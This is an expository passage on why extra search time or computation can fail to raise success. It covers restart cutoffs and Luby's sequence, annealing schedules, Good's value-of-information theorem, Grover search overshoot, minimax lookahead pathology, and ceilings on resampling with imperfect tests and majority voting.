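Suppose a program finishes in 1 second half the time and in 1,000 seconds otherwise, depending on its random choices. Its mean run time is (1 + 1,000)/2 = 500.5 seconds. If we restart it with new random choices whenever it hasn't finished after one second, each attempt takes one second and has a 50% chance of success, so the mean falls to 2 seconds. After ten seconds, the chance of having a solution is 99.9% with restarts and 50% without.

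A *cutoff* is the time after which we abandon a run. With cutoff c, the mean time to success is

m(c) = E[T | T ≤ c] + c × (1 − F(c))/F(c).

The first term is the average length of a successful run. In the second, (1 − F(c))/F(c) is the average number of failures before the first success, and each failure takes time c. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) derives this formula, assuming that restarting takes no time.

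A badly chosen cutoff can be worse than no cutoff. In the example, a cutoff of 500 seconds gives a mean of 501 seconds, slightly longer than with no restarts. A cutoff of 999 seconds gives a mean of 1,000 seconds, because we abandon every slow run one second before it would have finished. With a cutoff of half a second, no run succeeds.

Whether to restart depends on whether an unfinished run can be expected to need more time than a new one. In the example, a run that doesn't finish in the first second has 999 seconds to go, while a new run takes 500.5 on average, so we should restart. If the run has already taken 600 seconds and we can restart at most once, we should let it finish, because it needs only 400 more. Lorenz credits van Moorsel and Wolter with the general result that restarts can lower a finite mean run time if and only if, at some moment, the expected remaining time exceeds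 the mean time of a new run.

Lorenz also shows that restarts help if the median run time is less than half the mean. A run cut off at the median has an even chance of success, so the search needs two runs on average, which take at most twice the median time.

How much restarts help depends on the distribution of run times. They make no difference when run times are exponential. They slow the search when run times are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, because the expected remaining time then falls with every second of failure. They help with power laws, and in the 1/t example a cutoff of three seconds reduces the mean from infinity to about 3.1 seconds. For log-normal run times, Lorenz proves that some cutoff always helps, but the improvement is marginal unless the run times vary widely.

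Restarts can make a trap-prone search the better choice. Novelty, a variant of Walksat, has a setting that controls how random its choices are. On one hard formula, Hoos and Stützle found that a low setting made quick successes more common but left other runs stuck for a long time. With restarts at the right moment, the low setting beat the one that had been best without restarts. But its performance depended heavily on when runs were restarted, which hardly mattered at the other setting.

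### Restarting without knowing the run times

We need to know the run-time distribution to choose the best cutoff, and we usually don't. In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out how to set cutoffs whether or not we know the distribution.

If we know the distribution, the best strategy is to use the same cutoff for every run. The runs are independent, and we learn nothing new about the distribution from a failed run, so the cutoff that was best for the first run is also best for the next.

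If we know nothing about the distribution, we can give successive runs the lengths

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

in whatever unit of time we like. To extend the sequence, we repeat everything so far and then add the next power of two. The first 15 runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets 8 units of time in total. Whichever length suits the problem, it gets about as much time as any other.

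This sequence spends some of its time on runs of the wrong length. The number of different lengths grows with the logarithm of the total time, so if the best fixed cutoff gives a mean running time of m, the sequence gives a mean of at most a constant times m log m. Luby and colleagues proved that, apart from the constant, no strategy can guarantee a better result without knowing the distribution of running times. On the program that takes 1 or 1,000 seconds, the sequence takes about 2.2 seconds on average when the unit is one second, compared with 2 seconds for the best cutoff.

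Ashur and Har-Peled show that lengthening each run by a constant factor, such as doubling the cutoff after every failure, can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a program finishes after one second with probability 0.01 and otherwise never finishes. With a fixed cutoff of one second, it takes 100 seconds on average. If we start there and double the cutoff each time, there is a 60% chance that the first 50 runs all fail, and the next run has a cutoff of 2^50 seconds, or about 36 million years. The mean total time is infinite. They still think steadily longer runs may be the first thing to try in practice, since the method works well when a typical run finishes in a reasonable time.

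An even simpler alternative to Luby's sequence is to pick each run's cutoff at random, choosing the whole number t with probability 6/(π²t²). About 61% of runs then have a cutoff of one unit, 15% two and 7% three, with an occasional very long one. With high probability, this also takes at most a constant times m log m on average. Many computers can use this rule at once without coordinating, because a run's cutoff doesn't depend on its place in a sequence.

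Another of Ashur and Har-Peled's methods never abandons a run. It works on many copies of the program side by side, giving the second copy half as much time as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Levin search, described in the previous section, divides its time among different programs in a similar way. Pausing a run preserves the work already done but takes up memory, so they also suggest a compromise: keeping a limited number of paused runs and deleting the rest.

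### Local peaks

A hill climber starts from a random candidate and keeps moving to a better neighbour until it reaches a *local peak*, a candidate that is better than all its neighbours but may be far from the best overall. If 30% of starting points lead to the target and the rest lead to other peaks, F rises to 0.30 and stays there. More time doesn't help, because the hazard rate has dropped to zero. Ten climbs from independent starting points would raise the chance of success to 97%.

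A search can also be trapped while it keeps moving. Hoos (1999), in *On the Run-time Behaviour of Stochastic Local Search Algorithms for SAT*, constructs a small formula on which Novelty can cycle through the same four settings forever, flipping two variables in turn and never flipping a third that has to change.

R-Novelty, a relative of Novelty, fell into such traps on a planning problem about stacking blocks. It solved the problem in only 28 of 1,000 runs, although each run could last 100 million steps, because it had no way out of its loops. Hoos then changed the program so that 1% of its steps flipped a random variable from a random failing clause. The new version succeeded in all 1,000 runs, after about 8 million steps on average.

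Restarts also deal with traps, but they discard the search's progress. Suppose a problem has 20 independent parts, and a climb has an even chance of solving each one. Only about one climb in a million solves all 20, so a searcher who restarts from scratch needs about a million climbs on average. She would finish far sooner if she could keep the solved parts and work on the others. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, describe a problem of this kind on which restarted climbs do worse than simulated annealing, which can escape a trap without starting over.

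A searcher can reduce this waste by spending more time on the climbs that look promising. In *Efficient Multi-Start Strategies for Local Search Algorithms*, György and Kocsis (2014) run many climbs at once and keep estimating how high each could still get. They prove that if a single climb starting in the right region would need n evaluations, their method needs at most about n². In their experiments, the increase was much smaller.

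A search can also restart from the place where it got stuck. *Breadth-First Search vs. Restarting Random Walks for Escaping Uninformed Heuristic Regions* (Platnick, Tomasz and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that plan a sequence of actions, guided by an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. When the estimate stops improving, the program can search breadth-first, checking every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on. It can also take short random walks, returning to the same place after each failed walk.

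Whether breadth-first search or random walks work better depends mainly on the number of exits. Suppose every state leads to four new ones and the nearest exits are six steps away, among 4,096 states at that distance. Breadth-first search has to check all 1,365 closer states first. With one exit, it needs about 3,400 checks on average, while random walks of six steps need about 24,600. With 100 exits, breadth-first search still needs about 1,400, but the random walks need fewer than 250.

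In experiments on 220 large problems from families in which the exits can be arbitrarily far away, the breadth-first version solved 97 on average, and random walks with Luby's lengths solved 108. Walks of a fixed length solved between 80 and 101, depending on the length. But most of the advantage of Luby's lengths came from two families, and breadth-first search solved more of the problems where exits are always close.

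### When success is certain in the limit

The formula for F in terms of hazard rates gives a condition under which a search is certain to succeed eventually. Suppose the chance of hitting the target on try k is at least h(k), whatever happened on earlier tries. The chance of missing n times in a row is then at most

(1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(n)) ≤ exp(−(h(1) + … + h(n))).

If the sum of the h(k) grows without limit, the chance that the search has still not succeeded tends to zero. The earlier search with a chance of 1/(n+1)² in hour n can fail forever, even though each chance is positive. A searcher who doesn't know where the target is must therefore keep trying every region often enough for that region's chances to add up to infinity. Francisco Solis and Roger Wets published a theorem for random search based on a condition of this kind in 1981.

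This ensures that F approaches 1, but S approaches 1 only if the searcher also keeps her best find. Genetic algorithms, for example, maintain a population of candidates, combine and randomly alter them, and select which ones survive partly by chance, so the standard version can lose its best candidate from one generation to the next. Günter Rudolph proved in 1994 that this version does not converge to the best solution, while versions that always keep the best candidate so far do.

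Lehre and Oliveto illustrate the condition with two simple programs. Suppose each has to set a row of n switches and keeps a new setting only if it scores at least as well as the old one. Random local search flips one switch at a time, so it gets stuck at a local peak. The other program flips each switch independently with probability 1/n. It usually flips only a few, but it can move from any setting to any other in a single step with probability at least 1/n^n. Because this minimum is positive and the same at every step, the probabilities over all steps add up to infinity, and success is certain in the limit.

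Hoos proves a similar result for satisfiability programs that always have at least some fixed chance of taking a random step. If the current settings are wrong, at least one clause fails. A solution satisfies that clause, so it differs from the current settings in at least one of the clause's variables. Flipping a random variable in that clause therefore has a chance of moving the settings closer to the solution. With n variables, the solution is at most n flips away, so every stretch of n steps has some minimum chance of reaching it.

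### Simulated annealing and the deepest trap

Simulated annealing looks for the candidate with the lowest score, and escapes from traps by sometimes accepting a worse one. At each step the program picks a random neighbour of its current candidate and moves there if the score is no higher. If the score is higher by Δ, it moves with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is called the temperature. The program accepts almost any neighbour when T is high, but hardly ever accepts a worse one when T is near zero. A *cooling schedule* sets how T falls over time, imitating the slow cooling of a solid.

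The depth of a trap is the smallest rise in cost that the program has to accept on the way from the bottom of the trap to a better place. Let d* be the depth of the deepest trap that doesn't contain a best candidate. Bruce Hajek proved in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988) that, with a temperature that falls towards zero, the chance that the program is at a best candidate approaches one if and only if

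Σ exp(−d*/T(t)) = ∞,

where the sum runs over all steps t. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain the condition in terms of attempts to escape. An attempt to leave the deepest trap at temperature T succeeds with a probability of about exp(−d*/T), so the chances of escape have to add up to infinity, just as the hazard rates did above.

Hajek's best-known schedule is T(t) = c/log(1 + t). Each term of the sum then equals (1 + t)^(−d*/c), and the sum is infinite exactly when d*/c is at most one, so c must be at least d*. Only the deepest trap matters, because a schedule slow enough to escape it is slow enough to escape the others. With a smaller c, the program may cool too fast and never leave the deepest trap.

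This schedule is extremely slow. If the deepest trap is 20 units deep and c is 20, the temperature reaches 1 after about 485 million steps. At that temperature, the program still accepts 37% of the moves that make the solution one unit worse. Halving the temperature to 0.5 takes the square of that number of steps, or about 2 × 10^17. At a million steps a second, the program would reach a temperature of 1 in eight minutes and 0.5 in about 7,500 years.

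Practitioners often multiply the temperature by a constant factor below one at regular intervals instead. This cools far too quickly to satisfy Hajek's condition, but it can still work well. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review a large set of experiments on standard problems. For the problem of dividing a network into two parts with few links between them, annealing found solutions up to about 5% better than the best traditional methods did in the same computing time. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, it did better than simple repeated climbing but consistently did worse than a specialised method.

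### Certainty and feasible budgets

Hajek's theorem is about where the program is at a given time. If the program also records its best find, it only needs to visit a best candidate once. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that annealing then loses its theoretical advantage. The proven limit on its chance of failure shrinks as a power of time, while the chance of failure for a program that wanders at random shrinks exponentially. They don't conclude that wandering is better. The constants in both results are so large, often larger than the number of candidates, that the results don't establish that annealing beats checking every candidate.

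A program that restarts from a random candidate infinitely often is certain to reach the target, because one of those starts will eventually land on it. Hoos calls this result "practically irrelevant" because it takes effect only at run times even longer than those of random picking.

A guarantee can also greatly understate how well a program does. If a program takes a random step 1% of the time, Hoos's proof gives it a minimum chance of about 10^−511 of solving a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses in each stretch of 100 steps. Yet his improved versions of Novelty and R-Novelty solved every test formula of that size in every run.

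Suppose instead that the display on the 20-switch safe from the previous section counts the switches that are set wrongly, and the program that flips each switch with probability 1/20 treats a high count as good. In almost every run, the program will soon have all 20 switches wrong. It then rejects every change except flipping all 20 at once, which opens the safe. The chance of this is 1 in 20^20, or about 1 in 10^26, at each step.

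The program is certain to open the safe eventually. But at a billion steps a second, it would take more than three billion years on average, and its chance of escaping the trap within a year is about 3 in 10 billion. At the same speed, a blind search through the roughly one million settings would take about a thousandth of a second.

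## The argument that extra time cannot hurt, premise by premise

A locksmith who has two hours can do what she would have done with one hour, then do nothing for the second. If one hour gives her a 60% chance of phoning in the right code, two hours should give her at least 60%. This imitation argument is the best general reason for thinking that more time can't lower delivered success, and it doesn't depend on her skill or the difficulty of the problem.

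To write it down, let Π(t) be the set of plans that a searcher can carry out within budget t, and let S(π) be the chance that plan π ends with a right answer. If u is a longer budget than t, every plan in Π(t) is also in Π(u), so

max S(π) over Π(u) ≥ max S(π) over Π(t).

The inequality compares the best plan under each budget. It doesn't tell us that the plan a searcher will actually follow with more time is the better one. To reach that conclusion, we need five premises:

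1. She can imitate the shorter run.
2. She keeps her best find and recognises it as the best.
3. The target stays put, and waiting is free.
4. She knows when to stop.
5. Nobody reacts to her having more time.

The locksmith who crossed out the right code at two o'clock failed to recognise her best find, a problem the next section covers. The other premises can fail even for a searcher who judges every candidate correctly.

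### Good's theorem on free information

Extra time often brings extra information. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem that free information can't hurt an ideal reasoner. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

Suppose the locksmith must choose one of several acts, and can first make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. Let g(j, k) be the probability of result Eₖ multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. If she acts without looking, she has to pick one act for all the results, and the best she can expect is

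maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k).

If she looks first, she can pick a different act for each result, and she expects

Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k).

For each result, the best act is at least as good as any act she might have fixed in advance. So the second quantity is at least as large as the first, and strictly larger unless a single act is best whatever she sees.

For example, suppose she gives code A a 60% chance of being right and code B 40%. An unopened letter is equally likely to point to either code. If it points to A, her probability for A will rise to 90%, and if it points to B, her probability for B will rise to 70%. Without opening the letter, she would phone in A, with a 60% chance of being right by her own estimate. Opening it first and phoning in the code it points to raises that chance to 80%, the average of 90% and 70%.

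Reading the letter can still lower her chance of success. If the code is A, the letter misleads her one time in four, so her chance drops from 100% to 75%. If the code is B, her chance rises from zero to 87.5%. The 80% is the average of 75% and 87.5%, weighted by the probabilities she assigns to A and B, just as a search planner's computed chance of detection was an average over her map. Good's theorem is about this average, so it doesn't guarantee that more information raises the true chance of success in every case.

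In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes the proof's other assumptions. Looking at something must not change it, as happens in a comedy film he recalls, where a man who has to keep a match dry lights it to check that it is dry. The reasoner must also be certain that she will revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act.

Skyrms shows that the theorem extends to thinking without new evidence, as long as a locksmith trusts the beliefs she will end up with. This means that if she supposes she will give a code probability x after an afternoon's thought, her current probability for that code, on that supposition, must also be x. Ulysses fails this test because he expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but even supposing that it will, he still thinks they are dangerous. He therefore has himself tied to the mast. A locksmith who knows that she talks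 herself out of good answers when she is tired also fails the test, so the theorem gives her no reason to keep thinking.

### Algorithms that need their budget in advance

Suppose the locksmith hears that she has until five o'clock and decides to read all the owner's papers before she considers any code. If the client rings at three, she has nothing to tell him, because she planned for the longer budget. If she had expected a three o'clock deadline, she would have read only the recent letters and had a code ready.

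In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein named two types of algorithm. A *contract algorithm* receives its running time as an input, and may return nothing useful if stopped sooner. An *interruptible algorithm* can return its best solution so far at any time. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) gives hill climbing and simulated annealing as examples of interruptible algorithms. Its example of a contract algorithm fills in a large table of partial results, and the solution may be worthless until the important entries are complete. The line between the two types isn't sharp. An annealing program always has a current candidate, but if its cooling schedule is planned for ten hours, it is still accepting many bad moves after one hour.

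When the deadline is known, even a contract algorithm can easily imitate a shorter search. We give it the shorter running time and then wait. Imitation is harder when nobody knows how long the search will last. A trading program may have to decide the instant a price changes, and a robot about to hit something has to move at once.

Russell and Zilberstein solve this by running the contract algorithm repeatedly, doubling its running time each time, and returning the result of the longest completed run. With runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, the last one finishes at minute 15. If the interruption comes just before then, the method returns the result of the 4-minute run. Someone who had known the deadline could have used a single run of almost 15 minutes, about 3.75 times as long. For later interruptions the ratio can get closer to 4 but never exceeds it.

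Doubling is the best choice of multiplier. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4 for b = 2 and 4.5 for both b = 1.5 and b = 3. Zilberstein and two colleagues proved in 2003 that no other schedule on a single processor can guarantee a ratio below 4. More processors allow a lower ratio. López-Ortiz and colleagues proved the best possible ratio for any number of processors and problems. It is about 2.6 for one problem on two processors.

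A searcher who doesn't know her deadline can still make sure that extra time never leaves her with a shorter completed run. But she may then achieve only what a searcher who knew the deadline would have achieved in a quarter of the time.

### A quantum search that overshoots

In some searches, the chance of success rises to certainty and then falls again. Lov Grover's quantum search algorithm is the clearest example because we can calculate its chance of success exactly.

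Suppose one of four items is the target. A quantum register can hold all four at once, each with a number called its amplitude. Measuring the register gives a single item, and the chance of getting a particular item is the square of its amplitude. At the start each amplitude is 1/2, so the chance of getting the target is 25%, the same as for a blind guess.

Each step of the algorithm reverses the sign of the target's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average of all four, so that a number below the average ends up the same distance above it, and vice versa. After the first sign change, the amplitudes are −1/2 for the target and 1/2 for the other three, with an average of 1/4. The reflection turns the target's −1/2 into 1 and each of the others into 0. A measurement now gives the target with certainty.

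If we take a second step instead, the target's amplitude becomes −1 and the average −1/4. The reflection turns the target's amplitude into 1/2 and the others into −1/2, so the chance of success falls back to 25%. It is still 25% after three steps and returns to 100% after four.

Boyer, Brassard and colleagues (1996), in *Tight bounds on quantum searching*, give the general formula. With k targets among N items, the chance of success after j steps is

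sin²((2j + 1)θ), where sin²θ = k/N.

For one target among four, θ is 30°. *Early days following Grover's quantum search algorithm* (2017) explains the formula as a rotation. Each step turns the register's state by 2θ, so the state goes from 30° to 90°, where success is certain, after one step and to 150° after a second.

With one target among 2^20 items (about a million), success is almost certain after 804 steps and almost impossible after twice as many. The right number of steps also depends on the number of targets. Having four targets makes the problem easier, but a search of 804 steps then succeeds less than once in a million runs.

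The imitation argument still holds, since a searcher allowed two steps can take one and stop. But she has to know beforehand that one step is the right number. She can't find out by checking along the way, because a measurement gives her a single item and ends the run.

If she can check the item she gets, repeated runs solve the problem. Boyer and colleagues choose the number of steps at random below some limit, measure, and check the result. If it is wrong, they raise the limit by 20% and start again. When targets are rare, this takes on average less than four times the steps she would need if she knew the number of targets. Even when she knows the number, stopping a little early and restarting after failures lowers the average number of steps. For one target among 2^20 items, a run of 596 steps succeeds 84% of the time. With restarts after each failure, the average is about 706 steps, fewer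 than the 804 needed for near certainty in one run.

### Looking further ahead and choosing a worse move

An ordinary program can also do worse with more computation. Many game-playing programs use *minimax* search. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backwards, assuming each player will choose their best move. Almost everyone used to assume that looking further ahead led to better moves.

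Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the opposite in a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid filled at random with zeros and ones. One player cuts it in half vertically and throws one half away, then the other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square is left. If it holds a one, the player who moved last wins. The program estimates how good a position is by counting the ones.

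Nau calculated how often the program picks the winning move when only one of its two possible moves wins. He then simulated a second game with the same moves but a different way of filling the board. In this game, each branch of the game tree gets +1 or −1 at random, and a square gets a one if the numbers along the path to it add up to more than zero.

| Moves looked ahead | Pearl's game, 15 moves left | Second game, 14 moves left |
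|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 56.3% | 93.6% |
| 9 | 54.6% | 96.6% |
| 12 | 55.5% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a program that looks 13 moves ahead does no better than tossing a coin. At a depth of 14, it can determine the outcome and always chooses correctly. The harm from searching deeper therefore lasts over almost the whole range of depths.

A deeper search probably chooses worse moves because of how minimax combines estimates. Minimax takes the highest or lowest of several rough estimates, treats it as exact, and does the same at the next level, so errors can build up at each stage. Bad estimates near the end of the game can't be the explanation, because the estimates a deeper search relies on are much better. Counting the ones picks the right move 95% of the time with three moves left, compared with 59% with 15 left.

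Nau's second game suggests why deeper search usually doesn't hurt play in chess. In Pearl's game, the values of neighboring positions are unrelated. In the second game, strength changes gradually, so a strong position usually leads to other strong ones, and each estimate in one part of the tree is evidence about the others there. Chess positions also tend to change gradually in strength.

Looking further ahead can still lead to worse decisions. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found situations where this happens in two chess endgames, the board game kalah and the sliding-tile 8-puzzle. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), that work found the effect strongest when there are many possible moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the estimate can take only a few different values.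 The effect doesn't require an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* investigates it in programs that find routes across maps from commercial computer games.

Modern programs often use Monte-Carlo tree search, which adds positions to its tree one at a time and searches promising moves more. The usual version is guaranteed to find the best move given unlimited time, but Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that more search can make its decisions worse, even with perfect estimates, in games where every wrong move loses. Their proof requires the program to explore far more evenly than it would under any sensible setting, so it is weak evidence about normal play. Their simulations are better evidence, because they showed the same effect in a range of artificial games with estimates modelled on those of real chess programs.

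In real endgames the harm looks small. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared the program Leela Chess Zero with tables of perfect play. In endings with a king and a pawn on each side, its neural network alone made 20,884 mistakes in 4.7 million positions. With a search of 400 simulated continuations per move, it made 423. But in one position the network's first choice won, and searches of up to 1,600 continuations switched to a move that only drew, a worse result than playing without search. The program returned to the winning move for good after about 2,700 continuations.

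### When waiting has a price

Even Good's ideal reasoner must eventually stop gathering information. Skyrms imagines a case in which the reasoner can always get more free information and always put off her decision. Each choice to learn more looks harmless, but if she always makes that choice, she never acts and so gains nothing.

In most situations, delay also makes a solution less valuable. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Computational Limits*, illustrates this with a program whose best solution improves as it runs and never gets worse, while the value of acting on any given solution falls steadily. The best moment to act comes after about 2.5 units of time. After 4.3 units, the program would have done better to act on its first guess.

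The natural rule is to keep thinking only while the expected gain exceeds the cost of the delay. Suppose a locksmith gains £1,000 if she opens a safe, and each hour of work costs her £50. She should work another hour if her chance of opening the safe in that hour is above 5%. If her chance in hour n is 1/(n + 1), as in one of the earlier searches, she should stop after about 19 hours, even though she would be certain to succeed if she kept going.

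Looking only one step ahead can make a searcher stop too soon. Suppose the locksmith with ten keys from the previous section is opening a box worth £100, and each try costs her £15. The first try has a 10% chance of success, so on its own it is worth £10, less than it costs. But trying the keys until one fits takes 5.5 tries on average and costs £82.50, so the whole search gains her an average of £17.50. The same mistake would end any search with a slow start. The rule should therefore compare stopping now with the best plan for continuing, however long that plan is.

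The rule is also hard to apply because the searcher rarely knows how much a little more thought would improve her answer, and working that out takes time too.

A deadline is the extreme case, since an answer can lose all its value in a minute. Delay does harm more gradually when the target is moving. Suppose survivors at sea can drift one mile an hour in any direction from a known point. After t hours they are somewhere in a circle of πt² square miles. If an aircraft sweeps 20 square miles an hour along a random path, and the survivors are equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the hazard rate is 20/(πt²) per hour. The rate falls so fast that the total hazard stays finite. A crew that starts after five hours has at most a 72% chance of finding them, however long it flies, and one that starts after ten hours has at most a 47% chance.

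Suppose the crew could double its sweep rate by planning first. Doubling the rate doubles the total hazard, and doubling the starting time halves it. So a crew that is ready after five hours should plan only if planning takes less than another five hours. Real drift is more complicated, and *Probability of Success in the Search for a Moving Target* notes that even simple models of random motion usually have no exact formula for the chance of detection.

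(The searcher's own goal can also change while she works, which matters for some of the arguments about advanced AI later on.)

Rivals also limit how much extra time can help. If the locksmith and a burglar each have a constant 10% hourly rate of opening the same safe, and only the first to open it gains anything, her chance of winning can never exceed 50%. In a contest judged at a deadline, an extension for everyone can only hurt a leader who has already finished her entry.

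### When others react

Good's theorem applies when the world does not respond to what the reasoner knows. In a game against other people, extra time to learn can be a disadvantage. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give the example of games in which moving first is an advantage. The second player in such a game is worse off if she sees the first player's move.

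Suppose the safe holds ten gold bars, and two heirs must each submit a claim. If the claims add up to more than ten, neither heir gets anything. If they write their claims at the same time, five each is a natural outcome. But suppose the second heir has an extra hour, in which she will read the first heir's claim. Knowing this, the first heir claims nine. The second can then claim one bar or get nothing, so she ends up with four fewer bars than if they had claimed five each.

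The second heir loses because the first heir knows she will look at his claim. If she could read it in secret, or convince him that she would ignore it, he would still ask for five and she would lose nothing. The imitation argument fails here because she can't convince him. She can still write down five, as she would have done with less time, but he has already claimed nine.

In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) show that almost any result is possible when one player gets more information. It can help both players, only the one who gets it, or only the other, and it can hurt both. They found that the only exceptions are zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and then only under certain conditions. But *Positive value of information in games*, by Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, describes a general class of games in which all players benefit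 from more information.

Thinking longer can hurt a searcher, even in private, if someone else can predict her choice. Skyrms discusses a demon who predicts which of two boxes a person will choose and puts money under the other, $1,000 if that is box A and $1,100 if it is box B. As the chooser leans towards B, she realises that the demon probably foresaw this and put the money under A. As she leans towards A, the same reasoning leads her back to B. If she keeps thinking until she feels settled, she may never choose, and so get nothing, while a quick choice of either box would have given her a chance of getting the money.

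Whether free information can hurt also depends on how the chooser evaluates her acts. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that she would also take a visible $1,000. Suppose she may look inside the closed box first, and the predictor is just as accurate for people who look. Whatever she saw, she would then take the $1,000 as well, since the contents of the box would already be settled. According to *evidential decision theory*, which values an act by the outcomes it is evidence for, she should refuse to look, because looking is a sign that the box is empty.

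Skyrms shows that Good's theorem does hold in *causal decision theory*, in which only an act's effects count. The box's contents are already fixed, so looking can't make the money disappear. Causal decision theory still doesn't recommend that the demon's victim deliberate for as long as she likes, because she might never reach a decision. If she can safely choose at random, Skyrms suggests a time limit, after which her leanings at that point set the odds of her choosing each box. If the demon punishes random choices, Skyrms thinks causal decision theory can recommend choosing a box at once.

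## Finding a good answer and recognising it

Suppose a programmer is trying to fix a bug by guesswork, and each fix she writes has a 1% chance of being right. After 100 tries, the chance that at least one fix is right (F) has risen from 1% to 63%. But if she can't test them and sends her client one at random, the chance that it is right (S) is still 1%.

The imitation argument assumed that the searcher recognises her best find. How much of F she can turn into S depends on how good her check is, and some checks work less well as she applies them to more candidates.

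### Tests that pass wrong answers

Suppose the programmer has a set of automatic tests. They pass a right fix with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. She writes fixes until one passes, then sends that one. On any single try, she produces a right fix that passes with probability pa, and a wrong fix that passes with probability (1 − p)b. So whichever try gives the first pass, the chance that the fix is right is

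pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula. Take p = 0.01, a = 1 and b = 0.01. Out of 10,000 fixes, 100 are right and all of them pass. Of the 9,900 wrong ones, 99 pass. So 100 of the 199 accepted fixes are right, or about 50%. More tries make it more likely that something passes, so S rises from 1% after one try to 44% after a hundred, but it can never exceed about 50%.

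Writing more fixes after one passes the tests doesn't help the programmer. She will almost certainly write a correct one eventually, but about half of the fixes that pass will still be wrong, and she can't tell which from the tests.

The formula is easier to use in the form of odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are

p/(1 − p) × a/b.

Only the ratio of a to b matters, so rejecting half of all right fixes lowers the ceiling as much as passing twice as many wrong ones. To be 99% sure that an accepted fix is right, the programmer would need tests that pass only one wrong fix in about 9,800. She could also raise the ceiling by becoming a better programmer. If 10% of her fixes were right, it would be 92% with her existing tests.

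Running the tests twice would help if their errors were random. If each wrong fix had an independent 1% chance of passing each run, a fix that passed twice would be right 99% of the time. But if the tests don't include a date in a leap year, a fix that fails only in leap years will pass however often she runs them.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks. They used each set's original tests as the verifier and a much larger collection of tests to check which programs worked. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger collection. For some of these models, even unlimited tries would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

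They also considered the harm from accepting a wrong program. If a right program is worth 1 and a wrong one loses C, a program is worth accepting only if its chance of being right is above C/(1 + C). For C = 2 that is 67%, so our programmer, with her 50% ceiling, should not start. In their experiments, the best number of tries was often below ten even with no penalty for computation. Tasks that needed many tries tended to be harder, and a program that passed on a hard task was more likely to be wrong.

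The ceiling disappears when b is zero, as it is for a program that checks formal proofs. Such a checker may reject some good proofs, but that only slows the search.

### Majority voting

A searcher who has no test for her answers can still compare them with one another. If the right answer recurs while the wrong ones are all different, the most common answer is probably right. This works for questions with short answers, such as numbers. It is less useful for essays or programs, because two good ones are rarely identical.

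Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The remaining 30% of its answers are all different from one another. If we take the most common answer and break ties at random, the chance of success is:

| Number of votes | Chance that the right answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 100 | about 11% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% |

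The first few votes help because they rule out answers that appear only once. After that, the choice is between the two repeated answers, and the wrong one's lead grows by an average of 10 votes for every 100 cast. With 100 votes, chance typically shifts that lead by about 8 votes either way, so the right answer sometimes wins. With 1,000 votes, the average lead is 100 and the typical shift is only 26, so the right answer rarely wins.

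As more answers are sampled, a vote's chance of success approaches 100% if the right answer is more common than any other. A right answer that comes up 30% of the time would therefore be enough if no single wrong answer came up more than 20% of the time.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that voting accuracy on a set of problems converges to the share of problems whose most common answer is right, a limit they call the *modal ceiling*. When the most common answer to a problem is wrong but the model sometimes gives the right one, F tends to one while S tends to zero.

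They measured the ceiling using published samples from fairly small models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct made 256 attempts at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. It solved 88% of them at least once, but the vote was right on only 45%, which levelled off by about 64 attempts. In the notation used earlier, K was about 0.51.

Voting was still much better than a single attempt, which was right about 27% of the time. The model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the problems. Most of the vote's successes therefore came from problems where the right answer won without a majority because the other votes were split among different wrong answers.

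Bay and Yearick also used samples from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which contains 10,000 attempts per problem. On grade-school mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found the right answer to almost every problem at least once, but its vote was right on 87%, compared with 97% for the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Average accuracy in these data levelled off without falling, so the harm their title refers to occurs only on individual problems. A user with one question can't tell whether it is one of those problems.

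### The optimiser's curse

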